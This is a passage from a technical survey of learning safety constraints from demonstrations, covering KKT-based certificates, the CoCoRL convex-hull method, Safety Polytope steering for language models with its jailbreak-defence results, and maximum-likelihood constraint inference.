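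Stationarity therefore contains the product of a switch and a force, $qL$, which is not linear. If the force has known lower and upper bounds, the program can replace the product with a new variable $R$ and linear inequalities that require $R=0$ when $q=0$ and $R=L$ when $q=1$. This replacement is exact, so the solver can return actual values of $\theta$.

The replacement is exact only because the box's faces have fixed directions and $\theta$ just shifts them. If $\theta$ also determined which way the boundary faces, as it does for an ellipse of unknown proportions, the force would be the product of two continuous unknowns, the multiplier and the direction, which a mixed-integer linear program cannot express exactly. Chou and colleagues substitute an independent variable for the product. This variable must be zero where the multiplier is zero, but elsewhere it can take any value within its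 bounds, even one that no $\theta$ would produce.

### Why the certificates hold

Each method defines $F$ as the set of parameters that satisfy its conditions, and certifies a state as safe or unsafe when the state has that status under every $\theta$ in $F$. Every certificate is correct as long as the true parameter $\theta^*$ is in $F$, as proved earlier.

For the 2019 program, $\theta^*$ is in $F$ because the demonstrations are safe and every lower-cost trajectory violates the real constraint somewhere. For the 2020 program, $\theta^*$ is in $F$ because locally optimal trajectories satisfy the KKT conditions under the real constraint. Both theorems also assume that the learner knows the form of $g$ exactly and that $M$ is large enough. If $M$ is too small, the program enforces a condition that should be switched off, which might exclude $\theta^*$. The 2019 paper gives a formula for a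 sufficient value of $M$.

The learner can also discard the true constraint if the regularity requirement fails. Suppose the rule on the line is to stay exactly at 6, written as $(x-6)^2\le0$. The slope of this constraint at 6 is zero, so no multiplier can balance the −8 from the cost. The demonstration is optimal but doesn't satisfy the KKT conditions under the true constraint, so the learner would discard that constraint.

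Continuous motion creates a further gap, which the 2019 paper partly overlooks. It allows for some error in the guaranteed-unsafe set when the learner uses only a list of points along each trajectory, but claims that the guaranteed-safe set stays inside the true one, which may not hold. For example, suppose a trajectory along the horizontal axis outperforms a demonstration and has recorded points at −1, 0, 1 and 3, all of which demonstrations have visited except 0. The real obstacle is a small box around 2, which the trajectory crosses between two recorded points. The learner has to mark 0 as unsafe because it is the only recorded point not known to be safe. A box that covers both 0 and 2 would also cover 1, which is safe, so the learner certifies 2, the middle of the obstacle, as safe. Recording the points more densely would prevent this.

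Admitting extra parameters, by contrast, does no harm. If $F$ grows to a larger set $\hat F$, a state needs the agreement of all the old members and the new ones too, so

$$\bigcap_{\theta\in\hat F}S(\theta)\;\subseteq\;\bigcap_{\theta\in F}S(\theta)\;\subseteq\;S(\theta^*),$$

and the same holds for the unsafe sets. This is why the approximation for ellipses is acceptable. Loosening the link between the multiplier and the direction of the boundary lets in values of $\theta$ that the exact conditions would reject, but never removes $\theta^*$. The solver's answer for $\theta$ is then worthless as an estimate, while its certificates remain valid. They can also be complete. In a test where a robot arm had to keep a heavy object out of an elliptical area around some glassware, two demonstrations were enough for Chou and colleagues to certify every state correctly.

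### Asking about a state, and about the space around it

To classify a state $p$, the learner runs the same test as on the grid, once with $p$ forced to be unsafe and once with $p$ forced to be safe.

| With $p$ forced unsafe | With $p$ forced safe | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | Solution | Safe |
| Solution | No solution | Unsafe |
| Solution | Solution | Unsure |
| No solution | No solution | No constraint in the family fits |

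Chou and colleagues describe the first three answers. The last row follows from the same logic and is a warning, because an empty $F$ would otherwise certify every state as both safe and unsafe. A learner that runs only one of the two checks would not detect this contradiction.

A continuous space has infinitely many states, so the learner cannot check them one by one. It can instead find how far the certificate around $p$ extends by minimising $\varepsilon$ subject to the condition that some state within $\varepsilon$ of $p$ along each coordinate is unsafe under some $\theta$ in $F$. The solution is the distance to the nearest state that might be unsafe, so every box centred on $p$ with a smaller half-width is guaranteed safe. On the line with the limit at 6, a query at 4 returns 2. The learner repeats this from different centres to build up a region of certified boxes. Swapping "safe" and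 "unsafe" gives boxes inside the obstacle.

The nearby state is an unknown in this program, so the method works only if $g$ is linear in the state. For a curved boundary such as the ellipse, the learner can query individual states but cannot extract boxes.

If the obstacle is a single box, the learner can take a shortcut. The guaranteed-unsafe set is then an intersection of boxes, which is itself a box, so the learner can start from one state inside it and search outwards in both directions along each coordinate until it reaches a state that is not guaranteed unsafe. In six dimensions, this takes 12 searches. For the guaranteed-safe set, the learner continues each search until it reaches a guaranteed-safe state, then certifies everything outside the box defined by these end points. This leaves some safe states uncertified. For example, if only two candidate boxes remain and they extend in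 different directions, the box around both includes corners that neither covers.

### How a planner uses the answers

A planner can use the certificates in two ways. It can check each state of a plan against a region built in advance from certified boxes, which is fast. Or it can run the query on each state as it plans, which avoids having to cover the space but requires a solver run every time. In the glassware test, a query took 0.073 seconds on average, and planning two new motions took 2 and 6 minutes. If a query took 30 seconds, checking 1,000 states would take more than eight hours.

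When the certified-safe region is too small to connect the start with the goal, the planner can fall back on avoiding only the certified-unsafe region, but that plan is only "not definitely unsafe", as explained earlier. The learner can first query more states in the gap. A region built from a limited number of boxes is usually smaller than the full guaranteed-safe set, so these queries may certify enough additional states to close the gap without giving up the guarantee. If they return "unsure", only new evidence will help.

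### When the cost is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function. Chou and colleagues also allow a cost $c(\xi,\gamma)$ with unknown parameters $\gamma$, such as the relative weights of distance and rotation. If the cost is linear in $\gamma$, the stationarity condition stays linear and the program hardly changes. A state is then certified only if all combinations of constraint and cost that fit the demonstrations classify it the same way, so the certificate holds whichever allowed cost is the true one.

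The amount this certifies depends on what behaviour the allowed costs can explain, and very little on how many parameters they have. Chou and colleagues show this for a point moving in the plane around a box, with two families of costs. Writing $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta y_t$ for the horizontal and vertical parts of step $t$, these are

$$\text{A:}\quad \sum_t \left(\gamma_1\,\Delta x_t^2+\gamma_2\,\Delta y_t^2\right),\qquad \gamma_1,\gamma_2\in[-5,5],$$

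$$\text{B:}\quad \sum_{k=1}^{10}\sum_t\left(\gamma_{1,k}\,\Delta x_t^{2k}+\gamma_{2,k}\,\Delta y_t^{2k}\right),\qquad \gamma_{i,k}\in[0.001,5].$$

Family A has 2 parameters, and with it the method certifies only that the demonstrated states are safe, since every consistent constraint has to permit them. The family's weights can be negative, and a demonstrator with negative weights prefers a long path. Such a demonstrator would take the detour even if there were no obstacle, so the detour is no longer evidence of one. Family B has 20 parameters, but all its members penalise long steps. None of them explains the detour without the box, and the method recovers the safe and unsafe sets exactly.

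Besides negative weights, family A has the problem that it includes $\gamma_1=\gamma_2=0$, a demonstrator with no preferences, for whom every trajectory is optimal. This member alone would stop the learner from certifying any state as unsafe. The line example shows the same problem. With a cost of $\gamma(10-x)^2$, stopping at 6 gives $\lambda=8\gamma$. For any positive $\gamma$, however small, the limit must be 6. If $\gamma$ may be 0, the limit can be anything from 6 upwards. The result therefore depends on the lower bound of 0.001 in family B.

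### When the assumed shape is too simple

The learner may not know how many boxes it takes to describe the obstacles. Chou and colleagues start with one and add more until the program has a solution. This finds the smallest number of boxes that fits the data, which may be smaller than the true number.

Their counterexample has an obstacle that takes at least two boxes to describe and a learner that assumes one. Demonstrations reveal a forbidden point in each part, and the learner certifies the whole rectangle between them as unsafe, including some safe space. That error makes the robot take a detour, but the opposite error is dangerous. In the example at the start of this section, the learner certified everything from 5 rightwards as safe because there was only one box. If there were a second obstacle at 7, where no demonstrator had a reason to go, one box would still fit all the data. The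 learner would never add another, and a robot relying on the certificate could drive into the obstacle.

Chou and colleagues note that no amount of data can rule this out, because the demonstrations may never touch some part of the constraint. They recommend using an upper bound on the number of boxes if one is known. This restores the guarantee because the family then includes the true constraint, represented with the surplus boxes left empty. They add that the certified sets may become small.

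The loss is more drastic for the safe set. If the family allows even one box more than the data require, the learner cannot certify as safe any state that no demonstration has visited, just as with the grid. It can take a constraint that fits and put the spare box, made as small as necessary, on any unvisited state. The result still fits, because it makes no demonstrated state unsafe and still explains every detour. When the number of boxes is unknown, the learner can therefore certify unvisited states as safe only by assuming the smallest number that fits, and the data cannot confirm that assumption. Setting a minimum size for each box helps, because a large box may not fit between the demonstrated states, but this is also an assumption about the real obstacles.

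Limits on tilt or speed don't have this weakness. The safe set is itself a single box, so everything between the demonstrated extremes stays certified. This relies on the safe set really being a box. If a robot may tilt further when it moves slowly, the permitted combinations of tilt and speed don't form a box, and combining high tilt with high speed could be unsafe even though demonstrations have reached each value separately.

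The experiments show the effect of growing the family step by step. For a U-shaped obstacle, which takes three boxes, accuracy fell at the second of six demonstrations because the learner was covering the U with two boxes that were too big. Adding a third box at the third demonstration removed the error but reduced the certified area, since more constraints now fitted. For a diagonal bar, which no finite number of upright boxes can describe exactly, the learner needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes for one to four demonstrations. It covered much more of the space than the grid method did, but the theorem doesn't apply here because the family never contains the true constraint.

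The 2019 paper also claims that every box in a family grown this way touches the real unsafe set. According to its proof, any box that did not could be removed, so fewer boxes would have sufficed. But a lower-cost trajectory usually has several unvisited states, and a box on one of the safe ones satisfies the "at least one" condition just as well. Removing that box would leave the trajectory with no state marked unsafe. A single constraint returned by the program can therefore include an obstacle that doesn't exist.

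Representing the constraint by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions, avoids the need to choose a family. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, use the KKT conditions to find the states where a demonstration touches the constraint and the direction the boundary faces there, and fit the process to both. They then request a new demonstration, choosing a start and goal that should bring it into contact with the boundary where the process is least certain. In tests that included a real robot arm, this gave a more accurate constraint than choosing starts and goals at random. The method estimates a probable boundary and its uncertainty, so it no longer certifies states across every constraint consistent with the demonstrations.

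### The quadrotor experiment

The largest test in the 2020 paper involved a simulated quadrotor carrying a delicate load between two buildings. The learner had to find 23 numbers from six demonstrations: ten for the positions and heights of the buildings, six for the limits on the aircraft's orientation, six for the limits on its angular velocity, and one for the maximum control effort. The cost function was a weighted sum of squared changes in position and angular velocity. All six weights were 1, but the learner knew only that each lay between 0.01 and 3.

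The method started with one box for each constraint and added a second because no single box could account for the demonstrated positions. With all six demonstrations, solving the program took 19.4 seconds on a laptop. Queries about single states took 26.6 seconds on average, and extracting a box took 43.0 seconds. Chou and colleagues therefore computed a certified region in advance and gave it to a trajectory optimiser, which found new safe flights around the buildings.

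The earlier sampling method, which they ran for comparison with the exact cost, did about as well on simple limits such as those on rotation speed. It had trouble with the buildings. A quadrotor has momentum, so changing one position on its path changes others, and few cheaper trajectories point to a single forbidden state. With several unknown constraints, the sampling method also could not tell which of them a cheaper trajectory had broken, and its answer could switch from one to another as data came in. (In 2019 it had recovered a quadrotor's limits on rotation speed exactly from two demonstrations, but nothing else was unknown.)

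This experiment is good evidence that the method can handle 23 parameters at once, but it doesn't test the assumptions behind the guarantee, because it satisfied them by design. A trajectory optimiser produced the demonstrations, the true cost function was among those allowed, and the buildings were boxes. The demonstrations also came right up against both buildings. The learner would have missed a third building away from all six flights, and could have certified the space it occupied as safe.

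The method also needs the equations of motion in closed form. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* removes this requirement by fitting a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations and using that model in the KKT conditions. Four of the paper's tests used this approach, each with one unknown parameter and one demonstration.

| Simulated robot | True parameter | Estimate |
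|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt, a four-legged walker | −3.0 | −2.05 |

With a learned model, the true parameter generally no longer satisfies the conditions exactly, so the program minimises the total violation and returns the single value that fits best. This leaves no set of consistent constraints to take an intersection over. The walker must keep its horizontal position at or above the parameter, so the estimate of −2.05 is too strict by 0.95. That error is on the safe side, but the method does not prevent an equally large error in the unsafe direction.

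## Convex safe sets when the demonstrators' rewards are unknown

The certificates so far depend on knowing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, at least up to a few weights in the cost function. This is hard to know for drivers at a junction, where one is turning left, another is in a hurry, and a third dislikes braking hard. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), doesn't require this knowledge. It starts from a set of policies that all obey the same unknown limits and returns a larger set of policies that must obey them too. The demonstrators have to be safe, but they can have different, unknown rewards and don't need to be good at their tasks.

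The limits are CMDP constraints, so they cap average costs. The learner also needs a list of the features that the costs depend on, and this list largely determines what the method can certify as safe.

### Mixing safe policies

A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that describes one step, such as 1 if the car is speeding and 0 if it isn't. With $d$ features, the feature expectations of a policy $\pi$ are $d$ expected discounted totals,

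$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Lindner and colleagues assume that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, $c_j(s,a)=w_j^\top\mathbf f(s,a)$. The expected cost of a policy is then $J_j(\pi)=w_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)$, so each limit $J_j(\pi)\le\epsilon_j$ is a linear inequality in the $d$ feature totals $\mathbf f(\pi)$.

Now take two safe policies and toss a weighted coin before each run, following $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is

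$$\lambda J_j(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_j(\pi_2)\le\epsilon_j,$$

because an average of two numbers below the threshold is also below it. The safe policies therefore form a convex set in the space of feature expectations. Given safe demonstrations $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$, this set must contain their convex hull,

$$H=\left\{\pi:\ \mathbf f(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i\,\mathbf f(\pi_i),\ \ \lambda_i\ge0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^k\lambda_i=1\right\}.$$

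Every policy in $H$ is safe. This includes policies that don't randomize among the demonstrators' policies and behave like none of them, because two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected costs. The proof requires every demonstrator to be safe, since a single unsafe one could extend the hull to include unsafe policies.

### From the hull to a new CMDP

Suppose the features record whether a car is speeding and whether it is too close to the car in front. Multiplying the feature expectations by $1-\gamma$ gives the share of driving time spent speeding, $x$, and the share spent too close, $y$, with early steps counting for more. The learner doesn't know the true limits, which are $x\le0.2$ and $y\le0.2$. Three drivers provide demonstrations.

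| Driver | Speeding ($x$) | Too close ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |

Their hull is a triangle, and each of its sides gives an inequality:

$$x-y\le0.1,\qquad x+2y\le0.4,\qquad -2x-y\le-0.2.$$

All three inequalities have the form of a CMDP limit. The first, for example, caps the average of a cost that is +1 while speeding and −1 while too close. The learner can therefore give the inequalities and a new reward to any algorithm that solves CMDPs. Lindner and colleagues prove that solving this inferred CMDP is equivalent to finding the best policy in the hull. The number of inferred limits can differ from the true number, as it does here, with three instead of two.

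| New policy | $(x,y)$ | In the hull? | Actually safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (0.1, 0.1) | Yes | Yes |
| E | (0.2, 0.2) | No | Yes |
| F | (0, 0) | No | Yes |
| G | (0.5, 0.1) | No | No |

The learner can't certify policy F, even though F never speeds and never gets too close. The third inequality in effect requires a minimum amount of bad driving, because the learner doesn't know that these features are bad. For all it can tell, they could stand for checking the mirrors and signalling, and a driver who did neither might well be breaking a rule.

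Lindner and colleagues compute the inequalities with Quickhull, a standard algorithm. To avoid the unwieldy number of inequalities that many nearly identical demonstrations would produce, they add demonstrations one at a time, always choosing the one furthest outside the current hull, and stop when the rest are close to it. This cannot make the result unsafe, because leaving out demonstrations only shrinks the hull. If all the demonstrations have the same value for some feature, the hull is flat in that direction, and the code thickens it slightly. The thickened set extends a little beyond what the theorem covers.

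### What an average leaves out

Points in this hull correspond to mixtures of the demonstrators' policies, not to positions between their paths on a map. Suppose one driver passes a building on the left and another passes it on the right. An equal mixture of their policies goes left in half of its runs and right in the other half, so it never touches the building, even though the midpoint between the two paths is inside it.

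Whether the hull also contains a path straight through the building depends on the features. Suppose the only feature is the car's sideways position, which averages 0 for the driver on the left and 1 for the driver on the right. The path through the building averages 0.5, so the learner certifies it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that some weighted sum of the features is high inside the building and low on both sides, which is impossible with this feature alone. Adding a feature that equals 1 inside the building excludes the path, because both drivers have a total of 0 for that feature, and so does every policy in the hull.

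When there are finitely many states and actions, the learner can avoid choosing features by using the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Every possible cost is a weighted sum of these counts, so the assumption always holds. But if no demonstrator took a certain action in a certain state, that count is 0 throughout the hull, so no certified policy can take that action there either. The grid example had the same problem, since only visited cells were guaranteed safe. CoCoRL can certify new behaviour to the extent that a short list of features is enough to express the rules.

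A limit on an average also only weakly restricts any single run. A policy that speeds throughout one run in five and never in the others satisfies an average limit of 0.2. When no demonstrator ever triggers a feature, as with the building, CoCoRL infers a hard constraint, which every run must satisfy.

### Why the hull cannot safely grow

The certified set leaves out policy E, even though E was safe. Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, adding any policy to the hull risks certifying an unsafe one.

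The proof supposes that the inferred inequalities are the real limits. This is consistent with the demonstrations, because every demonstrator satisfies the inequalities and each one's policy is optimal under some reward. For drivers A, B and C, at the corners of the triangle, this can be a reward that is highest at the driver's own corner. For a demonstrator in the interior, a reward of zero everywhere works. If these were the real limits, every policy outside the hull would be unsafe. The hull is therefore the guaranteed-safe set from the first section, with policies in place of states.

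Further assumptions can enlarge the safe set. If the learner could also assume that speeding and following too closely only count against a driver, it could certify F and every other policy that does no more of either than some policy in the hull.

If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are linear in the features, the learner can also identify policies that are certainly unsafe, such as policy G. Going from A to B changes the two shares by (0.1, 0.1), and going from C to B changes them by (0.2, −0.1). Adding both changes to B gives (0.5, 0.1), which is G. Driver B liked B at least as much as A and C, so neither change can lower the driver's reward. Unless the driver was indifferent between all three, G is therefore strictly better than B, and the driver would have chosen it if it were safe.

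Lindner and colleagues show that these certainly unsafe policies form a cone beyond each corner of the hull, provided each demonstrator's reward distinguishes between at least two of the demonstrated policies. They also prove that this unsafe set is the largest possible. Policy E is in neither the hull nor the unsafe set, so the demonstrations don't determine whether it is safe.

### How many demonstrations it takes

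The hull is safe from the first demonstration onwards, but with only one demonstration it is a single point. With more demonstrations, a planner can earn more reward inside it. The regret for a new task is the best return of any safe policy minus the best return within the hull. Suppose the new task gives a reward of $x+y$, as for an impatient driver. The best policy in the triangle, B, earns 0.3 and the best safe policy, E, earns 0.4, so the regret is 0.1.

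The first convergence theorem assumes that all rewards are linear in the features, that demonstrators are exactly optimal, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The true safe set has some finite number $N$ of corners, and for any linear reward one of them is optimal. There is regret only if no demonstrator has yet shown the corner that the new task needs. If corner $v$ is best for a fraction $P(v)$ of tasks, the probability of this after $k$ demonstrations is at most

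$$\sum_v P(v)\,(1-P(v))^k.$$

Rare corners matter little because new tasks seldom need them, and common ones soon turn up. To keep the probability of regret at or below $q$, Lindner and colleagues make each of the $N$ terms at most $q/N$, which leads to

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(q/N)}{\log(1-q/N)}.$$

With 20 corners and $q=0.05$, this bound is 2,394 demonstrations, which is quite loose. A term $P(1-P)^k$ is at most $1/(ek)$, where $e\approx2.718$, so $N/(eq)$ demonstrations are enough, or 148 in this case. If all 20 corners are equally likely, 59 are enough.

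The number of corners can grow quickly, typically on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$ for $n$ limits and $d$ features. Ten limits on eight features could give around 10,000 corners, and even the tighter bound then requires more than 70,000 demonstrations. In a simple test with a single state, Lindner and colleagues found that adding features increased the number of demonstrations needed, but adding limits made no noticeable difference.

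Real demonstrators aren't exactly optimal. A second theorem assumes they are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose at random among safe policies, with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta G)$, where $G$ is the policy's return and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The regret still tends to zero, but the bound becomes

$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\log(q/N)}{\log\left(1-e^{-\beta d/(1-\gamma)}\right)}.$$

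For $\beta=1$, five features, $\gamma=0.9$ and the same 20 corners, that is about $3\times10^{22}$ demonstrations. The proof also wrongly treats a probability density as the probability of landing exactly on a corner. Where policies vary continuously, a noisy demonstrator almost never lands exactly on a corner, so some small regret remains after any finite number of demonstrations. The limit is still plausible, since some demonstrations will land closer and closer to each corner as their number grows.

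### Estimating the averages from recordings

So far the learner has known each demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. In practice, it has to estimate them by averaging over recorded runs, and errors can push the hull slightly past a limit. According to Lindner and colleagues, the probability that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds some limit by more than a tolerance $\tau$ stays below $q$ if the number of trajectories from each of the $k$ demonstrators satisfies

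$$n_{\text{traj}}>\frac{d\,\log(nk/q)}{2\tau^2(1-\gamma)}.$$

For 5 features, 2 limits, 100 demonstrators, $q=0.05$, $\tau=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this gives about 20,700 trajectories per demonstrator.

That number is too low. The appendix derives it from McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality depends on the square of the amount by which one trajectory can change the average, and the derivation leaves out the square. Since a step costs between 0 and 1, the discounted cost of a trajectory is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 in this example. With the square restored, the condition is

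$$n_{\text{traj}}>\frac{\log(nk/q)}{2\tau^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which gives about 41,500 trajectories per demonstrator, or just over 4 million in total. (The appendix uses a wider range of 50 for the cost of a trajectory, which would raise the requirement to about 1.04 million each.) The tolerance is strict, at 1% of the largest possible cost. Relaxing it to 10% reduces the requirement to 415 trajectories per demonstrator, which is still far more than most people would record.

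The learner can also put a confidence region around each estimate and keep only the policies that lie in the hull for all possible true values in those regions. With high probability, all of these policies satisfy the limits exactly. But finding this smaller set takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and the set may be empty if the regions are large. Lindner and colleagues say that if each demonstrator provides only one trajectory, a guarantee needs further assumptions, for example that the environment is deterministic or that every recorded trajectory is safe.

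### Why inverse reinforcement learning gives no such guarantee

Inverse reinforcement learning can also handle unknown rewards, but it cannot guarantee safety in a CMDP. Lindner and colleagues prove this with an example that has one state and two actions, where only the first step counts. The first action incurs one kind of cost, the second incurs another, and the average of each cost must be at most ½. The only safe policy is to choose each action half the time.

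Any reward that makes this policy optimal must give both actions equal value. Always choosing the first action is then also optimal, and its cost is twice the limit.

Looking instead for a single penalty that explains several demonstrators with different known rewards can fail. Take the same two actions and two demonstrators. The first gets a reward of 1 for either action, while the second gets 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. Both must choose the two actions with equal probability to stay safe, so the penalty must leave each of them indifferent between the actions. No single penalty can do this, because the first demonstrator is indifferent only if both actions are penalised equally, and the second only if the second action is penalised by 1 more than the first.

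CoCoRL handles this example correctly if the features record which action the agent takes. Both demonstrators are then at the same point, (½, ½), and the hull permits only their policy. The two proofs show that inverse reinforcement learning has no general guarantee, though it may still work well where a penalty is a good enough substitute for a limit.

### Gridworlds and a road junction

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in simulated gridworlds and in a driving simulator, each with three settings.

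| Setting | Gridworld | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer | Same kinds of goals, same dynamics | Same routes, same traffic |
| New task | Goals in other cells | Left and right turns in the demonstrations, then straight on |
| New environment | Some random moves in the demonstrations, then none | Defensive drivers nearby, then aggressive ones |

The gridworlds had 10×10 cells, with 20 goals and 10 cells that had limits on how often the agent could visit them. Across 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies, and their returns approached the best safe return as the number of demonstrations grew. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning reliably produced safe policies, including one that was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

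Lindner and colleagues also compared CoCoRL with an idealised form of imitation, which stores the demonstrators' policies and uses whichever gets the highest reward on the new task. This imitation method did exactly as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings, because a linear reward is always highest at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration.

Imitation became unsafe in the new environment. The same policy has different feature expectations when the dynamics change, and these may exceed the limits. CoCoRL instead keeps the inequalities and finds a new policy that satisfies them. The safety proof doesn't use the dynamics, so it still holds as long as the features, costs and thresholds stay the same. But the new environment might have no policy that satisfies the inequalities.

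The driving test had a four-way junction and four limits. The car could speed in at most 20% of steps, be too close to another car in 20%, be off the road in 10% and be in a collision in 5%. This means a policy that sometimes crashes can count as safe. To simplify the problem, Lindner and colleagues gave the learner only the four features that these limits concern, so it had to infer how much of each behaviour the drivers allowed themselves. With the full set of features, which also includes the car's speed, heading and destination, it would have needed more demonstrations, and more varied ones.

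The short list of features also let CoCoRL learn to drive straight on from demonstrations that only turned left or right. The destination wasn't among the features, so it didn't affect whether a policy was in the convex hull. Imitation did much worse on this task because it had no policy for driving straight on.

Over five seeds, CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, but CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high returns. With fewer, the hull was often so small that the optimiser found no policy inside it, and the car fell back on standing still in front of the junction, which is safe but earns no reward. The low violation rates include these cases, but Lindner and colleagues also checked the policies the optimiser found in the hull, and all were safe.

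Policies learned through inverse reinforcement learning achieved decent returns but often violated the constraints. They usually avoided crashes, which also lower the reward, but did not keep to speed limits and safe distances when doing so would have lowered the reward. They violated the constraints far more often on the new task, probably because the learned penalty was no longer the right size.

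### Polytopes inside language models

Chen, As and Krause (2025) apply the same geometric idea to text in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*. They treat writing as a CMDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The features come from the language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text. The safe region is a polytope in the feature space, so they call the method Safety Polytope.

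They cannot build this polytope as a hull. The time Quickhull needs for $N$ points grows like $N^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}$, and two of the three models they tested have 4,096 activations per layer, which would make the exponent 2,048. Instead, they train a classifier on texts labelled safe or unsafe. An encoder first turns the activations for text $i$ into a list $z_i$ of 16,384 non-negative features. The training then adjusts the encoder, the directions $w_k$ of the polytope's $K$ faces and their thresholds $b_k$ to minimise

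$$\sum_{i\ \text{safe}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\kappa+w_k^\top z_i-b_k\big]_+\;+\sum_{i\ \text{unsafe}}\big[\kappa-w_{k(i)}^\top z_i+b_{k(i)}\big]_+ ,$$

where $[u]_+$ is $u$ if positive and 0 otherwise. (Two further terms keep the weights small and most features at zero.) The first sum penalises a safe text unless it is inside every face by a margin $\kappa$. The second penalises an unsafe text unless it is outside its assigned face $k(i)$ by the same margin. A heuristic spreads the unsafe texts over different faces. While the model is writing, the method checks the activations for each new token, and if they are outside the polytope, it moves them back towards it with as little change as possible.

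CoCoRL's guarantee no longer holds after these changes. Suppose there is a single feature, with safe texts at 1 and 2 and an unsafe one at 9. The convex hull of the safe texts would run from 1 to 2. The classifier puts a boundary somewhere between 2 and 9 and treats everything below it as safe, including values that no example supports. If texts at 4 are also unsafe, it may well classify them as safe. It can even misclassify the training examples, because the formula penalises such errors but doesn't rule them out.

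The averaging argument also fails for the method of Chen and colleagues, who classify individual texts. CoCoRL's hull is safe because mixing two safe policies averages their expected costs, but a point halfway between the activations of two safe texts doesn't correspond to any mixture of policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is incomplete. The bounds they cite for learning polytopes assume, among other things, that a polytope can perfectly separate the safe and unsafe examples. Even when those assumptions hold, the bounds limit the error rate on data like the training data but don't guarantee that the polytope lies inside the true safe set.

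The method can still be a useful filter. Chen and colleagues tested it against nine ways of getting a model to produce harmful text. They used three of the nine for training and the adaptive attack only for evaluation.

| Model | Accuracy on test texts | Average attack success, before and after | Adaptive attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2% | 12.92% → 0.26% | 60% → 2% |
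| Ministral-8B | 90.8% | 55.77% → 3.25% | 100% → 14% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0% | 27.57% → 11.81% | 100% → 100% |

For Qwen2-1.5B, almost all of the remaining 11.81% attack success rate comes from the adaptive attack, on which the polytope had no effect, since the other eight attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time after steering. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, but some attacks on Ministral-8B led to incoherent text.

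*BarrierSteer* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports a test on another model, Gemma-2-9B, that varied the steering strength but not the faces. It attributes the attacks that still succeeded mainly to the limits of linear constraints and of the optimisation, not to weak steering. In a follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues keep the flat faces but also train the encoder so that the original activations can be reconstructed from its output. Two faces then worked best for 12 of 14 categories of harm on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies mostly between 96% and 99%. These figures are for texts from the same dataset as the training examples, and they leave tests against deliberate attacks to future work.

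## Maximum-likelihood and neural-network estimates of constraints

Safety Polytope's classifier labels every text as safe or unsafe, including kinds of text for which it has no examples. Most methods in inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), which infers constraints in CMDPs, do the same for states, returning the single constraint that best fits the demonstrations. This lets them handle robots with dozens of state variables and constraints of unknown shape, but none of the methods in this section guarantees that the permitted region lies inside the true safe set.

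### Forbidding states one at a time

An early method of this kind is Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It assumes that the demonstrator chooses trajectories at random but favours high rewards. Under a constraint $C$, a trajectory $\xi$ with total reward $r(\xi)$ has the probability

$$p(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if }\xi\text{ obeys }C,\qquad p(\xi\mid C)=0\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

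where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{r}$ over all trajectories that obey $C$. The learner looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding a state that no demonstration visited can remove trajectories from the sum. $Z(C)$ then shrinks, and the demonstrations become more probable.

Suppose four routes lead to a goal, through states $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, with rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Two demonstrations both go through $b$.

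| Forbidden states | Probability of choosing $b$ | Likelihood of both demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| $a$ | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| $a$, $c$ and $d$ | 1 | 1 |

A large environment has too many combinations of states to try them all, so the method is greedy. At each step it forbids the state whose ban raises the likelihood most, which here means $a$, then $c$, then $d$. Banning another unvisited state never lowers the likelihood, so the search stops when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a preset amount. If each ban has to double the likelihood, the search stops after $a$. If a factor of 1.5 is enough, it also forbids $c$. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023), say that methods of this type often end up forbidding everything the expert did not do.

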